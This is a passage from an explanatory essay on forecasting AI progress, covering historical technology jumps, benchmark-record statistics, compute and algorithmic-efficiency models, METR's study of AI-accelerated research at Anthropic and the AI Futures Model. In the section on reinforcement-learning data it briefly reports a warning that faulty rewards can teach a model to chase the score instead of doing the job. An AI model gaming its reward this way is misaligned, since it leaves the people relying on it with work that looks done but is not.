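| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of an object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
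| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Four of these were faster ways of crossing the Atlantic, and two of them show how steady progress can produce a jump. Planes became faster every year after 1903, but this didn't speed up Atlantic crossings until a plane could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. When Alcock and Brown managed it in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the record passenger liner. A ballistic missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean at all, so the first one to do so was bound to be far faster than any plane. AI Impacts suggests that someone who had watched rocket speeds rise could have forecast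 that jump.

Nuclear weapons and the new superconductor both followed a change in basic science. Physicists had thought their theory ruled out superconduction above about 30 kelvin, but the new material worked at over 90. The *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun seem to have come more from decisions to build something extreme. The ship weighed about five times as much as any before it and lost money for years, and apparently no one built a larger one for 40 years. The German army built the gun mainly to frighten Parisians.

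The size of a jump depends on the measure and the trend line the forecaster chooses. For example, the first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. British warships had been growing along a hyperbola, and if ships in general did the same, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of the trend, rather than 400.

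Jumps were also much rarer in measures close to what people wanted from a technology. AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend in 16 trends that each tracked a single product feature, such as the size of a ship, but only 0.3 per trend, none of them large, in six that approximated a product's overall performance. The ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018 contain no jump of ten or more years' progress, and neither do the error rates in the image-recognition contest that AlexNet won in 2012.

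The rate of progress can also change when a jump occurs. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconduction rose by 0.41 kelvin per year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 kelvin per year after it. AI Impacts calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking, but the pattern is still a reason to re-estimate the rate after any jump.

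### Why the count is not a frequency

AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its sample can help describe jumps but can't establish how common they are. Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one large, robust jump, and AI Impacts treats such figures as a loose upper bound for technology in general. There was also some bias toward undercounting, because the researchers followed certain trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps outside it.

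Even as an upper bound, the result depends on whether the forecaster counts jumps per year or per data point. The average trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps per year, which implies a 1% chance per decade. But 1.4% of new data points were such jumps, and data points in AI arrive quickly. The ECI had 13 record-setting reasoning models in about 21 months, so a 1.4% chance per record would imply about a 10% chance per year. The two annual estimates differ a hundredfold, and the historical data don't show whether jumps depend on time or on the number of attempts.

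Measuring jumps in years of progress also suits slow technologies better than fast ones. Nuclear weapons raised the power of explosives about 2,250-fold, or 11 doublings. If the time horizon of AI systems doubles every four months, 11 doublings take less than four years, so a proportionally equal leap in AI would not count as even a moderate jump. For AI, it makes more sense to count any gain worth a year or more of progress as a jump.

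### The size of records in machine learning

AI benchmark records are another source of evidence. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) modelled how much each new record improves on the last. They developed the method on speedrunning, in which players compete to finish a video game as quickly as possible, because a single game can have more than 50 records and an AI benchmark rarely has more than 15. They then applied it to 1,552 improvements on 435 AI benchmarks, using data up to November 2021.

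Error rates run from 0 to 1, so Erdil and Sevilla converted each one into log-odds, *L* = ln(error / (1 − error)). Their model for the improvement after record number *t* is

ln(*L*ₜ − *L*ₜ₊₁) = *α* + *β* ln *t* + *ε*ₜ.

On average *α* was −1.55 and *β* was −0.57, so improvements shrink as records accumulate. The random part, *ε*ₜ, had a standard deviation of about 1.08. To test the model, they held back the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and predicted it. The average error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for a forecast of no improvement. A version in which gains shrink exponentially did almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain.

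In the model, the tenth improvement on a benchmark is typically 0.057 in log-odds. If the best system gets 20% of answers wrong, a gain of that size lowers the error to about 19%, while one ten times as large would lower it to about 12%. Since ln 10 is 2.30, the larger gain is 2.1 standard deviations above the typical one, and the chance of a gain at least that large is about 1 in 60. Erdil and Sevilla estimated that it would happen in at most one record in 50, and concluded that sudden large gains were unlikely but possible.

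Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, offers a test on newer data. Anthropic reported that it scored 83% on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known software vulnerabilities, against 67% for Opus 4.6. That is a gain of 0.88 in log-odds. If Opus 4.6 held the record and this was the fifth to tenth improvement, such a gain has a chance of between 0.5% and 1.5% under the model. With a later score of 74% for Opus 4.6, the chance rises to between 2% and 4%. One gain of that size is not very surprising, because companies report dozens of benchmarks and people notice the most striking one.

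Other assumptions fit current progress poorly. Mythos Preview solved every Cybench challenge that Anthropic gave it, and an error of zero has no finite log-odds, so the model cannot handle a perfect score. The model also treats the random part of each improvement as independent of the others. Researchers in 2021 often built a system for one benchmark, but a single release can now set records on many at once. A forecaster who multiplied the small chances together would therefore badly underestimate the chance of a broad advance.

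Gains also shrink on a single benchmark. When scores near the test's maximum, researchers publish a harder one, and an index that combines the tests can keep rising.

### Adding jumps to a forecast

A jump can be added to an ordinary forecast as a small chance of a different outcome. Let *F*₀(*x*) be the ordinary forecast's probability that the measure ends up below *x*, on a scale of doublings. Let *p* be the chance of a jump within the period, and let a jump have size *s*ᵢ with probability *w*ᵢ. The combined forecast is

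*F*(*x*) = (1 − *p*) *F*₀(*x*) + *p* × (the sum of *w*ᵢ *F*₀(*x* − *s*ᵢ)).

To choose *p*, a forecaster can start by counting the years of AI data that contain a jump worth a year or more of progress. Time-horizon data go back almost eight years, and GPT-4 is the only real candidate. Laplace's rule of succession estimates a probability from a few trials by dividing the number of successes plus one by the number of trials plus two. With each year as a trial, it gives 10% a year if GPT-4 does not count and 20% if it does. The example below uses 15%.

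There is almost no evidence on how large jumps are, so the forecaster has to guess the sizes and state the guesses openly. A forecaster might assume, for example, that 60% of jumps are worth one year of progress, 30% two years and 10% four years. With a four-month doubling time, these are 3, 6 and 12 doublings, and the largest is slightly bigger than the nuclear case.

The ordinary forecast is the random walk from the earlier example, with monthly shocks of 0.35 doublings and 24 months of data. It starts from a time horizon of 40 hours. Twelve months later the results are:

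| Percentile | Without jumps | With jumps |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 59 hours | 64 hours |
| Median | 320 hours | 400 hours |
| 90th | 1,200 hours | 3,500 hours |
| 95th | 1,700 hours | 13,000 hours |

The median rises by only about a quarter, because most of the probability is still on years without a jump, but the 95th percentile rises more than sevenfold, since almost all of the top few percent of outcomes are years with a jump. The figure of 13,000 hours, more than six years of full-time work, is far beyond METR's measurement range, so it is better read as "too long to measure" than as a number of hours.

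Over longer periods, jumps also affect the median forecast. At 15% a year, the chance of at least one jump is 28% after two years and passes 50% during the fifth, after which a typical outcome includes a jump. Over such periods, simulation is easier than the formula. Each month, the program draws an ordinary step and, with a probability of about 1.35%, a jump with a size from the chosen list. After 10,000 runs, the forecaster calculates the percentiles of the results. Erdil and Sevilla used a similar simulation for speedruns, drawing both the gaps between records and the size of each improvement. Their average error eight weeks ahead was 3.17%, against 3.99% for assuming that the record would stand.

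A forecaster can easily count the same surprise twice. The monthly shocks already include every ordinary surprise in the record, so the jump component should cover only larger gains.

### Case one: the first reasoning models

Based on figures from Epoch AI, the first reasoning models were nine or ten months ahead of the earlier trend, which is too small a lead to count as a jump.

The change in slope mattered more than the 4.7-point gap at the release date. The ECI frontier has since risen by 14 points a year instead of six. The extra eight points a year exceeded that gap after about seven months and added up to 16 points after two years.

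A forecaster in June 2024 who extended the old pace for two years from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 points would have predicted 142. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, which is 3.4 years of extra progress at the old rate. With the same 15% chance of a jump and the same jump sizes, and leaving out ordinary noise, the mixture gives about a 3% chance of at least that much extra progress. A forecast with jumps would therefore have barely included the outcome in its range, and for the wrong reason, because the gain came through a series of records and not in one event. The mixture needs a separate component for changes in the rate of progress, such as a yearly chance that the rate doubles.

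### Case two: Claude Mythos

The April 2026 case is harder. The system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's tests, compares the slope of Anthropic's in-house index before and after a break. The slope after the break was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as before, depending on which of three earlier models marked the break. If the most recent of the three marks it, the later segment contains two models released two months apart. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the new model's score precisely, and Anthropic said it did not know whether the trend would continue.

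The model scored about 5.8 points above a trend line that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so it was about five months early. A random walk with the monthly shocks used above gives roughly a one-in-ten chance of a surprise that large over half a year, so a jump component is not needed to explain the result.

The lead was somewhat bigger in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks and put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had seen no difference between the two models, partly because they used results from an early version of Mythos and partly because several of the tests were close to saturated.

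Data from the software companies that used the model showed a much sharper rise. At 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities reported in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. Epoch AI warns against reading this as a leap in ability, because Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search. Much of the rise may have come from increased spending. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, the search found one low-severity vulnerability.

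The jump is hard to see on METR's measure. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives an estimate of 16 hours for an early version of Mythos, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Opus 4.6 was at 12 hours two months earlier, and a four-month doubling time would have raised that to about 17 hours over the same period.

Later models seemed at first to confirm that the jump was a single step. Anthropic noted in July that Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were on the old trend line. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz took Opus 4.7's result as a sign that Mythos was ahead because it was a larger model. In June Anthropic had found Mythos 5 about as far above the old line as Mythos Preview, and in its system card for Mythos 5.1 it called the earlier gain "a one-time event that shifted the entire trend line upward".

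METR's November report suggested otherwise, since the steeper slope it found began in October 2025, months before Mythos. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Mowshowitz, METR also thinks that AI systems doing research probably caused most of the acceleration, whereas Anthropic had credited the gains in Mythos Preview to human researchers.

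So Mythos was probably an early, conspicuous point on a steeper trend rather than a jump, and its unusual size made the change look sudden. Much of METR's evidence is redacted, so a single jump is still possible. A forecaster can weight the two explanations, say 70% for the steeper trend and 30% for the jump, and combine their forecasts in the same way as those for years with and without a jump.

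### When many small advances smooth each other out

A good argument for keeping *p* low is that capability grows through many separate improvements in chips, data, training methods and software. Some are much bigger than expected and others are smaller, but these differences largely cancel when many improvements are added together. If *n* independent improvements each have an average size of 1 and a standard deviation of *c*, their total has an average of *n* and a standard deviation of *c*√*n*. The relative uncertainty is *c*/√*n*, which shrinks as *n* grows.

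With Erdil and Sevilla's standard deviation of 1.08 in logarithms for the random part, *c* is about 1.5. Ten improvements of the same typical size would together have a relative uncertainty of 47%, and a hundred would have 15%. This may be why measures of overall performance jumped so seldom in AI Impacts' data.

The cancelling depends on independence, and a shared cause removes most of it. If the improvements have a correlation of *r* with one another, the relative uncertainty becomes

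*c* √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

If the correlation between improvements is *r* = 0.2, a hundred of them have an uncertainty of 68% instead of 15%, and adding more barely reduces it. A new training method that raises scores everywhere creates this kind of correlation, and reasoning models are the obvious example.

The argument also fails if a few improvements are far larger than the rest. The lognormal distribution in Erdil and Sevilla's model has finite variance, but they had at most 13 improvements on any one benchmark, too few to rule out a heavier tail. With a heavy enough tail, the largest single advance can make up a sizeable share of the total no matter how many others there are.

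Thresholds cause a different problem, because improvements no longer simply add up. Planes got faster for sixteen years, but this didn't affect the transatlantic record until they had enough range to make the crossing. Similarly, if an AI agent's work is usable only when it completes every step of a job, users could see years of gradual gains arrive in a single release.

Finally, there may be fewer independent advances than it seems, because developers combine hundreds of advances in each large training run and choose the run's timing and size. A company that skips a size, as Brunel did with his ship the *Great Eastern*, can put several steps of ordinary progress into one model.

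## Forecasting from compute, data and algorithmic efficiency

Extending a trend uses only past capability data, even when the forecaster allows for breaks and jumps. In another family of methods, the forecaster predicts compute, data and algorithmic efficiency separately, then converts the total into a capability score. The extra work is useful when one of these inputs is about to depart from its past trend, for example because of a chip shortage that has not yet affected any released model.

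### From inputs to a score

The conversion needs a rule that links effective compute to a measure of capability. For the ECI, forecasters can use the rule of about 15 points per tenfold increase. For time horizons, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimated in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that the horizon grows as effective compute to the power 0.454, so a tenfold increase in effective compute makes it about 2.8 times as long.

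Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If compute grows fourfold in a year and efficiency 3.5-fold, effective compute grows 14-fold. The ECI then rises by about 17 points, and the time horizon grows by a factor of 14^0.454, or 3.3, doubling roughly every seven months.

If a developer gets no additional compute for a year but efficiency still improves 3.5-fold, effective compute grows 3.5-fold instead of 14-fold. Efficiency may improve more slowly, however, because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. In the simplest version of Whitfill's model, efficiency rises by a fixed amount each year if experimental compute stays constant, and by a fixed percentage if it grows. A 3.5-fold annual gain is a continuous growth rate of 125% a year, so without compounding, efficiency reaches 2.25 times its starting level after a year.

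| Case | Compute | Efficiency | Effective compute | ECI | Horizon, from 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | × 4 | × 3.5 | × 14 | +17 | 133 hours |
| Compute stalls, efficiency unaffected | × 1 | × 3.5 | × 3.5 | +8 | 71 hours |
| Compute stalls, experiments limit efficiency | × 1 | × 2.25 | × 2.25 | +5 | 58 hours |

If efficiency keeps improving on schedule during the stall, the developer ends the year a factor of four behind, about six months of normal progress, and never falls further behind. If a shortage of experiments slows efficiency gains, the algorithms are also behind schedule when the new chips arrive, and the total delay gradually grows to a full year.

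Input models contain less independent information than they appear to, because nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers often estimate it by calculating how much effective compute the observed growth in capability would require, then attributing to efficiency whatever growth in physical compute does not explain. A forecaster who then assumes that every input will keep growing at its past rate reproduces the past capability trend. Nagy and colleagues met the same problem when they compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on production. The method adds information only when the forecaster expects the growth rate of an input to change.

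### Compute

The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, an account of the industry in the second quarter of 2026. That is about fivefold a year. Part of this growth cannot be repeated, because it came from switching existing chip-making capacity to AI. Factories were already making close to 100 million graphics processors a year, mostly for video games.

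More of the growth now has to come from spending. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold at the time of the article. Growth sped up largely because Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI, and made up an increasing share of the total.

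Compute has grown much less regularly in individual training runs than in total. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used in the largest runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 2023, so three years at that pace would give 1.3 × 10²⁷ to 2.6 × 10²⁷ by the spring of 2026. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used under 10²⁶ operations, and IT之家 reported that many used far less. Those models used less than a thirteenth of the low end of the extrapolated range, and some of them advanced the frontier of capability.

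GPT-5 had already used less compute in its main run than GPT-4.5. Inferring capability from the size of the training run would have given the wrong answer in both cases. In IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations can miss capable models, and that the company has recommended 10²⁵ since June. He also says that Anthropic probably trains more efficiently than its competitors, so its figures may not apply to them.

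Compute still matters when training runs get smaller, and McCandlish stressed in the same statement that it is still an important foundation of AI research and development. The final training run is a small part of what a company spends on research (Whitfill and colleagues assume a tenth in one of their checks), and most of the rest goes to experiments. A forecaster should therefore track total research compute, which depends on data centres that companies announce years ahead, and bear in mind that a company can choose a different run size for each model.

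### Algorithmic efficiency

Estimates of efficiency growth vary widely. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues estimate about sixfold growth a year, roughly twice an earlier estimate by some of the same researchers. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold, with a 95% interval from about twofold to 37-fold. Over three years, 3.5-fold annual growth multiplies efficiency by 43, while sixfold growth multiplies it by 216.

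Kaplan's disclosure allows a rough check. Suppose that a Claude model released in the spring of 2026 scored 160 on the ECI, about 34 points above GPT-4. At 15 points per tenfold increase, it needed about 185 times GPT-4's effective compute. If its training used at most 10²⁶ operations, less than five times GPT-4's total, then efficiency improved at least 39-fold over three years, or 3.4-fold a year. If it used half as many operations, the rate would be 4.3-fold a year. These figures support the published estimates, although they depend on a conversion rule fitted to older models.

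Efficiency progress has also shifted from pretraining to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models improved through reinforcement learning while their pretraining loss stayed flat, and Kaplan's figures for Anthropic show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's in-house index. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 12 points lower.

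OpenAI's loss then fell steeply in 2026. Pachocki, writing for OpenAI, attributes this mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. A forecaster who tracked only pretraining or only reinforcement learning would have seen a plateau followed by a leap. Their combined progress was steadier because the two happened to advance at different times, and they may not keep doing so.

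Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI scaling, is concerned that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured loss. OpenAI admits that it used little held-out text. The loss also cannot fall to zero, because no model can predict human writing perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest loss possible. Near that minimum, reductions in loss will look small even if the models are improving quickly.

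### Data

When ChatGPT came out, developers also had a reserve of existing digital text. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and that developers would use it all between 2026 and 2032.

When developers run out of training text depends on how much compute they use. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that a developer should increase text and model size at the same rate, so fourfold growth in compute calls for about twice as much text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. If that amount doubled every year, it would use up a stock of 300 trillion tokens in a little over four years, around the end of 2028. If training runs stay below 10²⁶ operations, as most of Anthropic's have, the text will run out later.

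In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts at a task, so the data developers need are tasks and a reliable way to check answers. Some fields have far more of these tasks than others. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas said in Patel's 2025 interview *How Does Claude 4 Think?* that this kind of training had finally worked for language models, but that this had been shown conclusively only in competitive programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

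Badly designed tasks can also do damage. Kaplan warns that faulty rewards can teach a model to chase the score instead of doing the job. Adding tasks therefore doesn't always add useful data, and no public series tracks task quality. Forecasters have reason to make separate projections for checkable and uncheckable work, because the two depend on different supplies of data and a shortage in one need not show up in the other.

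### A study of slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker published their study in November 2025 to find out what would happen to time horizons if compute growth slowed. They start with two equations. In the first, the time horizon *Y* depends only on effective compute, the product of efficiency *A* and training compute *C*:

*Y* = *F*(*AC*).

The second describes how algorithms improve:

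d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) *E*^*λ*.

*E* is the compute used for experiments. The exponent *λ* measures how much research speeds up with more experiments, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. Economists use the same equation for research in general.

When experimental compute *E* grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency *A* settles at *λ*/*β* times that rate. Halving the growth rate of *E* therefore eventually halves that of *A*. The growth rate of training compute *C* also halves if training and experiments receive fixed shares of total compute. If *F*, which maps effective compute to the time horizon, is a power law, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of effective compute. Halving the growth rate of total compute then eventually halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so the horizon takes twice as long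 to double.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family comes in several sizes that share the same algorithms, so differences between sizes mostly reflect compute. The time horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line on a log-log chart, across about four orders of magnitude, though the line levelled off somewhat at the top. A single slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, and 95% after a correction for how well each model balanced training text and model size. Whitfill and colleagues call the result consistent with the theory but not decisive.

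They used the same slope to estimate efficiency gains. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year, which requires 14-fold growth in effective compute. If compute accounts for a factor of four, efficiency gains must account for the remaining factor of 3.5.

The forecast used OpenAI's projections of its own spending, under which compute grows at about the old rate until roughly 2028 and then slows. This moved the date for a one-month time horizon at 50% success from 2029, on the simple trend, to 2033. At 80% success, the delay was seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the growth towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

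The forecast changes fairly little if algorithmic progress depends on people as well as compute. When Whitfill and colleagues added research staff to the equation, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The forecast is more sensitive to whether the levelling-off at the top of their chart is real. If it is, each further step in capability needs more compute than the last, and a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

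### How its baseline looks in late 2026

The study's baseline is already out of date. METR's November update put the time horizon at about 40 hours, growing roughly tenfold a year. At that pace it would reach one month in the middle of 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown in compute begins.

A slowdown could still delay longer horizons. Suppose the horizon is 40 hours in October 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months until January 2028, when its growth rate halves. It would then reach a working year of 2,000 hours around November 2028 instead of June, a delay of five months. If the doubling time had already gone back to seven months in October 2026, the same slowdown would delay the working-year horizon by about two years, from early 2030 to early 2032.

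The constant that links compute to horizons has also changed. Between 2018 and 2025, both grew three- to fourfold a year. Horizons now grow tenfold a year, and there is no evidence that compute has sped up to match. By the study's formula, tenfold growth in the horizon requires effective compute to grow about 160-fold. If compute still grows fourfold, efficiency has to grow 40-fold.

There are two main explanations for growth above the compute trend. *METR Time Horizons* attributes it to reinforcement learning, which gave companies about two years of ordinary progress without raising compute costs faster than before. Developers can make that kind of gain only once. The other explanation is that AI systems now contribute to research themselves. Whitfill and colleagues deliberately left this out of their model, and noted that the model would stop being accurate once AI labour could speed up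 research without more compute. The first explanation implies that growth will fall back towards the compute trend, and the second that it may keep rising.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence on the second explanation comes from METR's Anthropic study, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of progress in pretraining and reinforcement learning, compute figures and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews. METR wrote a report of roughly 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information from it.

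METR measured a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's in-house index. Overall, it judged the true figure to be around twofold on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's current acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that AI use accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, with a lot of uncertainty. If so, Anthropic's pace without AI would be about 1.2 times its earlier pace.

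The 80% applies only to October 2026. METR notes in its summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that other causes probably played a large role when the acceleration started in late 2025. Dating the break to October 2025 therefore conflicts with attributing it entirely to AI-assisted research.

METR had expected less acceleration. It explains in its summary that a clear acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on compute, so some other input would have had to grow remarkably fast. Effective compute normally grows 14-fold a year, with compute growing fourfold and algorithmic efficiency 3.5-fold. A pace 1.9 times as fast means growth of about 150-fold a year. If compute still grows fourfold, efficiency must grow about 38-fold, almost the same as the 40-fold implied by METR's time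 horizons.

METR's interval for the acceleration runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which implies an efficiency gain of between 13-fold and 400-fold. A 400-fold gain is hard to believe, so either the true acceleration is below the top of the interval or a given gain in effective compute now raises the index more than it used to. The match between 38 and 40 is also weaker support than it looks, because the index and the time horizons both rely on tasks that a computer can check.

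METR notes that its estimate could also be too high because Anthropic may have improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025. If Anthropic's normal pace were 20% higher than the measured baseline, the acceleration would be 1.6-fold instead of 1.9-fold. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had risen further by the end of the study and the index has sometimes understated practical effects.

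METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more details, and it had little confidence in this conclusion.

Anthropic's redactions keep the public from settling these questions. McCandlish defended them in a statement published by ETV Bharat, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. METR had also reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in August, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the report understated the acceleration. Because of the redactions, forecasters have to rely on METR's judgement, but METR has no obvious motive to flatter Anthropic and has contradicted it on the main point.

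### Productivity and progress

Reports from inside AI companies often give much larger numbers than 1.9, mainly because they measure something else. Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. METR treated these answers, which came from informal Slack polls, as very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and one person's speed is a different measure from the company's speed.

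Code output is easier to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before 2025, and that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, modelled what the increase would mean for a researcher's output if a line of code were still worth as much as it used to be. All of his models gave a gain of more than twofold. Other METR staff disagree with him.

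Suppose a researcher spends a third of the working day on code, and each 1% increase in code raises total output by about a third of a percent. An eightfold increase in code then multiplies total output by 8^(1/3), or 2. If coding takes a quarter of the day, the exponent is 1/4 and total output is multiplied by about 1.7.

Others have argued for lower figures. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6-fold in early 2026, up from 1.4-fold at the start of the year. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged a claimed fourfold productivity gain very unlikely under a strict reading, in which the company would value its AI systems as much as having staff who did four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings.

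METR's results imply that if AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, it has about doubled the rate at which algorithms improve. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate that labour has about two-thirds of the weight in algorithmic research at OpenAI and compute one-third. If doubling both inputs doubles the pace, doubling it through labour alone takes about three times as much labour. That is above Kwa's minimum and far below 12. It may be slightly higher than Redwood would accept, but the calculation rests on several rough numbers.

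### When feedback would sustain itself

Faster research produces better AI, which can make research faster still. Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on a few exponents. If AI systems did all the research labour on a fixed stock of chips, a tenfold gain in efficiency would let a company run ten times as many AI researchers.

Whitfill and colleagues use a weight of 0.67 for labour and a value of 0.95 for *λ*/*β*, which multiply to 0.64. Because this is below 1, the extra researchers can't fully make up for ideas getting harder to find. With *β* equal to 1, the growth rate falls to 44% of its earlier level after a tenfold gain in efficiency, and the feedback loop weakens.

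This conclusion could easily reverse, because better algorithms may make each AI researcher more capable as well as cheaper to run. If a tenfold gain in efficiency were worth a hundredfold increase in labour, the result would be 1.27 instead of 0.64, and the gain would nearly double the growth rate. Nobody has measured this effect well enough to say whether the result is above or below 1. The weights also come from data on human researchers, who can't be copied when software improves.

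### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has tried to forecast the whole loop. Its first forecast accompanied *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which a leading company has a superhuman coder by March 2027.

The AI Futures Project released the AI Futures Model in December 2025. It simulates an AI company step by step, using the forecaster's assumptions about how compute and staff change over time. The model estimates how much coding AI systems can do from effective compute, partly through METR's time horizons. The company uses this coding labour and compute to run experiments, and "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run, determines how much it learns from them. The results raise algorithmic efficiency, which raises effective compute for the next step. One of the model's main outputs is the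 date when AI can do all of a company's coding.

The December 2025 model put full coding automation about three years or more later than the April version, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. In April 2026 the group moved its forecasts earlier because METR's time horizons had been growing faster than expected. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

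According to Mowshowitz, METR's November report pushed many forecasters towards even earlier dates. He puts Anthropic several months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule. The report also undermines the main reason for the December delay, since Anthropic's pace seems to have doubled while people still direct the research. Benjamin Todd extrapolates from the company's internal automation figures and expects Claude to lead its research by mid-2027 and come close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

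Critics worry that the forecast dates depend heavily on assumptions that data barely constrain. In June 2025 a pseudonymous physicist, titotal, published a critique of the first model. One of the model's curves made each doubling of the time horizon take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, all the later ones together take 36 more, so the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months whether it starts at one second or one day. If each doubling takes 5% less time, this happens after 80 months, and if the doubling time stays constant, it never happens. Seven years of noisy data aren't enough to tell these cases apart.

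The later model replaces some such curves with explicit mechanisms, but it requires more guesses, including about research taste and how far labour can replace compute. METR has published a version by Kwa with only eight parameters. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research was late 2032, well after the dates Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a few months later. The details of the model shift the forecast by several years, so a single date from either model conveys false precision.

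A good way to use such a model is to change one uncertain parameter at a time and report how far the forecast date moves. Evidence is most worth collecting on the parameters that move the date most. METR's estimate of how much AI already speeds up research is valuable, even with its wide interval, because the first and second AI Futures models differed mainly on that quantity.

### Erdil's case for first principles

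Ege Erdil, who modelled benchmark records with Sevilla, argued in "What AI can currently do is not the story" (Epoch AI, 2025) that the abilities of present systems are a poor guide to the long-run effects of AI. He said forecasters should instead reason from first principles about what the technology could eventually do and what it would take to get there.

This reasoning led him to later dates than the AI Futures Project's. In "The case for multi-decade AI timelines", also from 2025, he expected the full automation of remote work to take about two decades. He thought AI still lacked many abilities, and that each would need a large increase in compute. He also doubted that automated AI researchers could set off an intelligence explosion by themselves, because they would run out of compute for experiments.

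His point about compute is strong over long periods. If compute grows fourfold a year and a dollar buys a third more of it each year, spending must triple annually. After six years the budget would be 729 times larger, which no company or country could afford. Steady growth in compute must therefore end, and a trend line fitted to capability scores would not predict this.

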